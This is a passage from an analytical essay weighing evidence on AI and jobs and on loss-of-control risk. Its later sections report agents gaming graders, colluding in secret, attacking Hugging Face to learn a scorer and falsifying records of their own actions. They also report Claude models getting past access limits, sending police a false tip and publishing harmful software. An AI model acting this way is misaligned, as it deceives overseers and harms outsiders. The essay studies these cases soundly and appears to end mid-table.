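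Adjusting for education matters much more: it halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the data are consistent with no effect. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Exposed jobs and graduate jobs overlap so much that it is hard to tell these explanations apart using statistics alone. But in occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs also shrank while the least exposed grew, which a problem specific to graduates would not easily explain.

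To account for overhiring, the researchers left out technology firms or computer occupations, which barely changed the results. They also traced the gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed jobs back to 2018. Employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by late 2022, but overhiring does not explain the further 17-point decline.

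The most serious doubt is whether the payroll sample represents the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The researchers' summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the government weights its survey.

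The figures are presented as descriptions, not as measurements of what AI caused, and that seems right. There is good evidence that AI-exposed occupations at the firms studied have become harder for young people to enter, and fairly good evidence that AI is one of the reasons. The national effect could be several times smaller than the headline figure.

### The missing office jobs

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining, compared white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. Had that trend continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). There are about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added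 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had never been hired.

The size of the shortfall depends on the years chosen for the trend. Levanon's earlier *Three Million Missing Jobs* projected forward the 1.9 percent annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and estimated a shortfall of 3 million jobs, about 8 percent below trend, for a similar group of industries. The November figure is about 4.5 percent below trend. Neither baseline is wrong, but the 2010s were good years for office work, so a trend based on them makes later years look worse.

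The report's researchers named higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring as possible causes. A comparison with a trend cannot separate these from AI, because all three pull employment below the trend. The end of overhiring explains a return to the trend more easily than a drop to 1.5 million below it. A general shortage of workers does not explain why other industries kept growing. Weak demand also fits poorly. The Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026) noted in February that finance, information and business services were losing jobs while their output rose. Higher interest rates remain a serious alternative explanation, because expensive borrowing can push even a growing company to cut costs.

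The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the wider economy. This is a better comparison than the trend line because the wider economy serves as a control group, though the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

### France, Canada and Britain

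Evidence from other countries is useful because their interest rates, schools and pandemic policies differed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Comparing young people across occupations accounts for a general slump in youth hiring, but a slump confined to office work would produce the same pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes similar findings about young workers in Britain.

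The central bank had also surveyed about 7,000 French firms that spring. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that 31 percent of those users had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. France's treasury, DG Trésor, concluded that it was too early to determine the total effect on employment, partly because firms still used AI only modestly.

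Canadian evidence points the other way, at least at first sight. A Statistics Canada study in November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. That would be expected in a weak economy, and Canada's was weak amid its trade dispute with the United States. In January, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Mehdi and Frenette, also of Statistics Canada, had found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They warned that some of the differences they did find had begun before AI was widely available.

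Researchers at the Bank of Canada looked instead at how easily people found work. The Logic reported that the gap in job-finding rates between the workers most and least exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points by 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at virtually the same rate. Both results can be right. A decline in unexposed jobs shows that AI is not the only cause. Hiring may have fallen everywhere because of the economy and fallen further in exposed work for some other reason, possibly AI.

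### Pay and output per hour

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the payroll study. They compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data to measure exposure to AI. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the most exposed occupations than in the others, and they found no effect on employment. They concluded that firms were holding down wages instead of cutting staff.

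Their method removes fixed differences between occupations and anything that affected all occupations in the same year, but not a change that hit some occupations harder at about the same time as AI arrived. The wage effect was strongest among the lowest earners and service workers and absent among top earners, which is surprising for a technology that people use mostly in well-paid office work. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and the end of those raises is at least as good an explanation as AI.

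Output per hour, which the 1960s commission used to test the earlier alarm, shows little sign so far of AI replacing people on a large scale. In November 2026 Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Part of the recent growth in output comes from spending on AI rather than from AI doing the work. Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent.

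Even if AI explained every missing office job, we would expect only a small effect on productivity. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. If AI now did the work of 1.5 million people, output per hour would be about 1 percent higher than otherwise. Spread over the three and a half years since white-collar employment began to fall, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which ordinary variation would hide. If machines instead did the work of a tenth of the workforce and output stayed the same, output per hour would be 11 percent higher, which would be obvious in the data. Productivity figures are therefore a good test of claims that AI is replacing a large share of the workforce, but a poor test of claims about smaller losses.

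### Why layoff announcements are poor evidence

The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Cuts attributed to AI reached a record in its March 2026 report, according to 4 Corner Resources. Such figures get a lot of attention but are hard to use for several reasons.

Employers choose which reason to give for job cuts. A company that overhired or lost customers will sound more competent to investors if it blames AI. Some employers have the opposite incentive, since staff and politicians may resent being told that software is replacing workers. Without knowing which motive is stronger, an observer can't tell whether the count of job cuts attributed to AI is too high or too low.

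Announced job cuts are also only plans, and counts of them leave out hiring. A bank that announces 1,000 cuts in one department and hires 1,200 people in another is counted as losing 1,000 jobs. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even a record number of AI cuts can be a small share of layoffs. And if the main effect of AI is that firms don't fill junior posts, as the payroll records suggest, announcements will miss it.

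Even an honest announcement of job cuts may reflect what a company believes about AI more than what AI can do. The consultancy BCG has warned that some companies are cutting more jobs than the technology can take over. A clerk dismissed because of such a mistake is still out of work, but the firm may soon need to hire a replacement.

Layoff records are more useful when the government collects them and researchers add a comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one such study of college-educated workers in California, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs in jobs exposed to AI. That finding is a reason to keep watching layoffs, even though reduced hiring explains most of the change so far.

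### What figures from 2026 can tell us about 2030

Dario Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment covers the period to May 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will add 8 percentage points to the unemployment rate by then, and that its effect doubles every year. The effect would be 4 points in May 2029, 2 in May 2028, 1 in May 2027 and only about 0.7 in November 2026. The rate moves by that much for many other reasons, so 4 percent unemployment today is compatible with 12 percent in 2030.

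Low unemployment figures are still some evidence against the forecast, because they rule out faster paths to mass unemployment. If they had an 80 percent chance of appearing when the forecast is right and a 95 percent chance when it is wrong, someone who began by putting the chance of mass unemployment at 16 percent should lower it to about 14 percent. The same 4 percent reading in May 2029 would be far stronger evidence, since unemployment on the imagined path would by then be 8 percent. Forecasts with later dates are even harder to test now. For example, HR Dive reported a scenario from Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, in which unemployment among information workers could reach 21.2 percent by 2032.

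Alarmed people make the reverse mistake when they treat the gap among young workers as proof of what is coming. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If young workers' jobs in those two groups had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, the whole sample would have only about 1 percent more jobs today. Many of the people who did not get those jobs will have found others.

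The gap is also growing too slowly to fulfil Amodei's other forecast, the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent in 43 months. If it kept falling at that pace until May 2030, the total decline would be about 23 percent. (Jobs held by people under 26 are not quite the same as entry-level jobs, but close enough for a rough check.) The decline would have to speed up a good deal to fulfil the forecast. It may, since the models are improving quickly, but firms may instead cut junior hiring once and then settle at a lower level. Today's data would look much the same in either case.

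The gap supports the narrower claim that AI is making some careers harder to start. Someone choosing a first job has more reason to worry about that than about 20 percent unemployment.

### The data nobody collects

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. The government's monthly household survey covers too few people to follow, say, 23-year-old accountants. Payroll companies have data on enough workers, but not from a representative set of employers. Nobody systematically records why a firm decided not to fill a post.

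The proposed AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is an attempt to fill that gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had:

- laid off, substantially because AI had taken over their work
- hired, substantially because of AI
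- not replaced after they left, for the same reason
- retrained because of AI

The department would publish the results. Counting hires as well as losses would correct the one-sidedness of layoff announcements, and counting unfilled posts would cover the channel that matters most in the payroll data. But under the bill, employers would still have to judge what AI had caused, and they would have the same motives as now to exaggerate or hide it. A company that plans a smaller graduate intake would also have no departing employee to count.

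Asking employers for facts would avoid both problems. If firms reported how many people they employed and hired in each occupation and age group, and which tasks they had given to AI, researchers could compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times. The comparison would be imperfect, since early adopters may differ in other ways, but it would no longer depend on anyone's explanation. Under the federal government's AI Action Plan, the Department of Labor is supposed to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which could do this work. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* proposed several ways for the hub to collect data.

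## Judging warnings about loss of control

Forecasts of mass unemployment failed because machines could do only some tasks, cheaper goods led people to spend more, new work appeared and firms were slow to change. These factors protected workers, but they would not correct an AI system that was pursuing the wrong goal, and rising demand would give such a system more to do.

Loss of control over AI would also cause a different kind of harm from unemployment. Unemployment builds up over months, most people keep their jobs, and a government can respond, as Congress did in 1964. Unemployment is also measured monthly, while control over AI has no such statistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can recover from, even if they affect a tenth of the world's people, and existential ones that it cannot. After an existential catastrophe,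 nobody can learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

Opposing views about loss of control are also harder to reconcile than opposing views about jobs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired hopeful conclusions with worried ones. The two contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs about existential risk but only 37 percent of pairs about jobs. A person can consistently believe that AI will ruin some trades and still leave the country with plenty of work, but hopeful and worried views about whether AI will escape human control are not as easily combined.

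One lesson from the job forecasts does apply to warnings about loss of control. Twentieth-century predictions of what machines would be able to do, such as Herbert Simon's, were often decades too early.

### An old warning with few deadlines

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the possibility of losing control to machines in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought machines that could think would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage, which he did not date, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

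Norbert Wiener, who had wrongly forecast mass unemployment in 1950, made a separate argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. A machine told to win a war game might win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied that machines have no will and that nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. That reply is weaker now because engineers train today's models on examples and scores instead of writing their rules, so they cannot simply look up what they have put in.

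In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design still better machines. He expected someone to build the first such machine before the end of the century and welcomed the prospect, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes how the idea moved from philosophical speculation into the research plans of AI companies. Critics such as the researcher François Chollet argue that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would prevent an explosion.

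Good's missed deadline was for building the machine, not for a disaster. Two later warnings came closer to predicting a disaster by a given date. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years, and that computers might then keep people as pets. Minsky later denied the forecast. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030. The first deadline was missed in 2023, and the second is still to come. Paul Christiano's warning covers the three years to November 2029, which have not ended either.

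If both the Life and the Vinge forecasts count as false alarms, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is true at 25 percent. That figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, because two cases are hardly any evidence. Both forecasts also failed because the machines did not arrive on time, so we didn't learn whether people would lose control of them. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry and nobody builds a lorry that heavy for sixty years, the bridge's survival doesn't show whether the engineer was right.

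### The argument in four steps

The modern argument is easier to judge in parts:

1. Capable systems act on goals. They keep working towards a result and look for another route when something blocks the first. This does not require feelings or consciousness.
2. Training may instil goals that nobody intended.
3. Systems with such goals may resist correction, because being switched off or retrained would stop them from reaching the goal.
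4. People may fail to stop them.

The next table summarizes the evidence for each step and gives invented estimates from two observers. Each percentage assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | Worried observer | Doubtful observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems act on goals | Strong, for goals within a single task | 90% | 70% |
| Training instils unintended goals | Good, mostly from coding tests | 80% | 40% |
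| Such systems resist correction | Partial; agents have tried to fool automated checks | 60% | 20% |
| People fail to stop them | Almost none | 50% | 10% |
| All four | | 22% | 0.6% |

The observers never differ by more than a factor of five on any one step, yet their final answers differ nearly fortyfold. They also differ most about the last step, where there is least evidence to settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also divides the chance of an AI catastrophe into four component probabilities, and reports no known expert estimates of any of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that chance.)

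The first step is the least controversial. AI agents now work on a single exercise for a day or more, trying one approach after another. But people set those exercises, and an agent can persist at an assigned task without having a lasting aim of its own.

### An experiment on what training instils

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which of these the model has learned, just as a teacher may not be able to tell a pupil who loves history from one who only wants good marks.

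In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows its developers. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a situation in which the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The first copy would break the promise more often if the model seeks reward, and the second would if it follows its developers.

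The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it had read that honesty would score well. The same tendency to side with the grader grew during training on harmless questions about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, company leaders or the grader, and it correctly identified which one each time.

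This is good evidence for the second step, but only for a modest kind of unintended goal. The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the public never used them. They came from one training run, and nearly all the tests involved coding. Reading either set of documents also affected behaviour, since the early version broke its promise less often afterwards. The method also cannot show whether a model seeks high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else.

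A model that seeks high scores is very different from one that seeks power. It behaves well when a good grader is watching. The danger comes when the grader is absent or mistaken, or when the model can tamper with it. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that ordinary safety training will remove the tendency to seek high scores, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety grader rewards will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

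### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents tried to tamper with a grader during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days at the company.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved their tasks by the intended method, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check.

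The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack began soon joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR read expressed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records it read contained small, successful falsifications.

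This is the best evidence so far for the third step, because the agents worked against a means of checking them. But wherever they explained why they falsified records, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Their shared aim was to pass a test, and METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to do so by 13 July. The attack shrank when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face then cut off their access. A takeover would require agents that pursued a much larger goal and kept going when people tried to stop them.

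The investigation left important questions open. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, which excluded earlier incidents and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they described these agents as often unreliable.

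In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The evidence supports calling it a major warning shot. The suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast that the next serious case will be hidden or too large to stop, and the events of July cannot show that.

### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less dramatic cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their web access. In one case, a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according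 to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal. The cases show that models sometimes overstep their instructions outside a laboratory, but sending the police a false tip does not give a model power or protect it from correction. The report also draws its examples from the company's own records, so it cannot show how common such actions are.

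A month earlier, Anthropic had published a closer study of four more serious incidents, in which models doing hacking exercises broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library while stating in its written reasoning that everything around it was simulated.

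To test whether that mistaken belief explained the model's behaviour, researchers reran the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

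These incidents support the first two steps but provide almost no evidence for the third. Each agent worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. People had told the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. A search that began with about 481 million records found no other case as serious, although an earlier, smaller search had missed one of these four incidents.

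Such actions can still be common under the wrong conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers hacking tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Quoting only the 481 million records or only the 9 in 43 runs gives a misleading impression of the risk.

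### Whether people could stop it

The disagreement about the fourth step is clearest in two interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both men think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

LeCun expects a contest of measures and countermeasures, as with earlier technologies. He thinks advances will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people will have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single fault for a century or more while changing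 itself, and that there would be no chance to recover from a fatal error.

Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to distrust any guarantee of safety, but it does not show that disaster is likely, because many faults are harmless and people may catch others in time. LeCun's argument depends on the defending systems being reliable, and the recent evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated helped one another, which is a problem for any plan that uses copies of a model to guard against that model.

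Hugging Face cut off the agents that attacked it, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, although it continued in most reruns. This is mildly reassuring, but none of the agents was trying to keep itself running.

### Looking for a comparable catastrophe

With so little direct evidence about the last step, people turn to past cases.

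| Reference class | What the record contains | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Thousands of inventions, none of which ended civilisation | Almost none could pursue a goal |
| Nuclear weapons | No nuclear attack since 1945, but several near misses | A bomb does not make plans |
| One species displacing another | Many extinctions as humans spread | Engineers did not design humans, or test them first |
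| Self-copying computer programs | Some escaped their makers; people contained them | They could not respond to the people removing them |

Judging AI by the record of new technologies gives the most comforting answer, partly because people can count as many harmless inventions as they like. Adding the zip and the bicycle makes that record longer but no more relevant. The record also couldn't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

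Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for the size of the harm. If each of the 81 years since 1945 counts as one trial without a nuclear attack, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1.2 percent for the next year. That is the chance of any attack, not of extinction. The years are also not independent, since the same governments and treaties lasted through many of them. The comparison is more useful for judging whether governments can manage a danger after a warning. Governments have limited nuclear testing and the number of states with weapons, but inspectors can look for uranium plants more easily than for dangerous training runs.

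People worried about AI often point to the animals that humans wiped out. The comparison illustrates how a more capable species can destroy another without hating it, simply by wanting the same land. But it is a poor basis for estimating how likely this is. Dogs, rats and wheat benefited from humans, so the rate depends on which species one counts. Engineers can also inspect an AI system, retrain it and cut its power, while the animals had no such control over humans.

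The last class is smaller but closer to the fourth step. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended. It disrupted thousands of machines, a large part of the internet at that time, and administrators took several days to remove it. People have contained every such program so far, but none of these programs could analyze how people were responding and adapt.

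None of these classes fits all four steps of the argument, so no single class can supply a probability for the whole. Researchers can assess the first two steps without an analogy, by testing AI systems directly.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

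"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, examines three ways to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. The first is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does. The essay rejects animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, because none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts reveal how the frequency falls as the size rises. Nobody has an equivalent theory for technical progress and government. The third is personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

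A good track record would not settle whose estimate of the danger is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under ordinary scoring, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better, and under another common scoring rule it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field or take up forecasting.

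The size of the estimated probability of extinction matters if a government uses it in a cost-benefit calculation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000. An expected loss of 80 million lives might seem to justify stopping AI development when a loss of 800,000 might not, but nobody can show which probability is nearer the truth.

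Agreement among many estimates can be weak evidence that they are right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to a survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas human AI researchers had given answers from 0 to 100 percent. The models had learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement is mainly evidence of what people have written. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 241 answers would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

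Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One good reply, from a reader commenting below their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked for policies that also help if it is high.

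People who work on forecasting add that someone who refuses to give a number is still making a forecast. Calling a risk "negligible" gives a probability, but a vague one that different readers will interpret differently. People who give a number can also say in advance what would change it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 10 percent might agree that a particular event would be alarming, and then see which of them had expected it.

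Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who uses the estimates at all to give more weight to experienced forecasters than to AI experts. Later results weaken that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had been settled by then. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the experienced forecasters had underestimated it more.

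Their objection is valid against precise figures. Nobody has the evidence to tell a 1 percent risk from a 5 percent risk, so a policy that is sensible at one and foolish at the other has no secure basis. But the objection does not justify treating the risk as zero. Like any other forecast, an estimate of the risk also needs a date and a definition of the harm.

### What should change an observer's mind

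Even without a reliable starting estimate, an observer can work out which events would be more likely if the argument were right than if it were wrong.

| Step | Should raise concern | Should lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Systems act on goals | Agents carry an aim that nobody gave them from one task to the next | Agents keep to their assignments through years of heavy use, even as they become more capable |
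| Training instils unintended goals | Models with full safety training side with the grader against their developers, in work other than coding | Researchers trace an unintended goal to its cause and remove it, and it does not return in new tests |
| Such systems resist correction | Agents hide their actions from people, or try to prevent a shutdown or retraining | Models stop at the first sign of real harm, without needing proof |
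| People fail to stop them | An incident continues after its developers try to end it | Monitors catch sabotage that outside testers have planted without warning |

The pace of AI research matters too, because it determines how long people have to correct a mistake before the next model arrives. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The other 157 researchers invited did not take part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If they do, outsiders will see fewer of the events in the table, so a year with few reported events will be less reassuring.

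A model's assurance that it is safe deserves little weight in either direction, since a safe model and a deceptive one would both give it. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises also deserves little weight. Højmark and colleagues found models that identified a conflict between grader and user as a trap, and then gave the answer they expected the testers to want.

The same problem affects the most encouraging result of 2026. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. We would expect such a fall if safety training were working. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real one. A similar fall in tests that models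 could not distinguish from real work would be much stronger evidence.

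## Weighing who is warning and who is reassuring

An assurance from a person or an AI model is worth little if they would give it whatever the facts were. A mechanic may know a lot about brakes, but if they tell every customer to replace them, customers can't learn from that advice whether their own car needs new ones.

Testimony is evidence when the speaker knows something the listener does not, would say something different if the facts were different, and is not just repeating a source the listener has already counted.

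The second condition is often a matter of degree. Suppose a more honest mechanic recommends new brakes for 95 percent of cars that need them and 50 percent of cars that do not. The recommendation is then only 1.9 times as probable if the brakes are worn as if they are fine. But the mechanic is ten times as likely to say the brakes are fine when they are than when they are worn (50 percent against 5), because saying so loses a sale. A statement against the speaker's interest therefore deserves more weight than one that serves it, as long as the listener knows what that interest is.

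The third condition is easy to overlook because repetition looks like confirmation. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and an accountant who has seen its books warns that it will. If such a warning is three times as probable when a bank is failing as when it is sound, the chance rises to 25 percent. Nine newspaper columnists then read the accountant's report and warn their readers too. If they would publish whatever the accountant wrote, their columns add no evidence. Suppose instead that each columnist first calls a contact at the bank, then publishes 95 percent of the time if the bank is failing and 90 percent of the time if it is sound. The nine columns together are 1.6 times as probable if the bank is failing as if it is sound, so the chance rises to 35 percent. If all ten people had examined the books separately and made their mistakes independently, the chance would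 be over 99.9 percent.

Polls and open letters can count many people who all rely on the same few sources. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64 percent feared losing jobs to AI. Most of them probably learned of the danger from the same few forecasts in the news, so the poll is good evidence of public fear but very weak evidence of future job losses.

### Witnesses then and now

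In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a university mathematician, warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, offered reassurance. Today the heads of the companies that build AI give some of the loudest warnings.

| Today's witness | Nearest counterpart in the 1960s | Possible gain from warning | Possible gain from reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI laboratories | Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM | Attention, investment, rules that suit large firms | Sales, fewer restrictions |
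| Laboratory staff | Engineers such as Samuel | Influence over their employer | Safe jobs, valuable shares |
| Academics | Economists such as Robert Solow and Charles Killingsworth | Grants and publicity | Company funding, a name for sober judgement |
| Investors | Industrialists on the 1966 Commission | Belief in the power of what they own | Higher share prices, light regulation |
| Think tanks and campaign groups | Unions, the Triple Revolution signers | Donations from worried people | Donations from technology firms |

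Everyone in the table has something to gain, so pointing out a motive rarely settles who is right. It helps more to ask which claims each person is qualified to judge. Staff at AI labs know what their models can do, but have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals will buy them or where laid-off clerks will find work.

Watson stood aside from the recommendations on computers, which kept IBM's interests out of them but also meant they lacked the support of a member who knew the industry from the inside. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, which made electronic components, did not stand aside. The union leaders predictably called for more urgency, and the industrialists predictably wanted more about the benefits of technology. The concessions each side made to the other, about solvable problems and about help for displaced workers, are better evidence than those positions.

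### What the experts believe

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so a headline based on either answer alone would mislead. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 120 percent.

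The next table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
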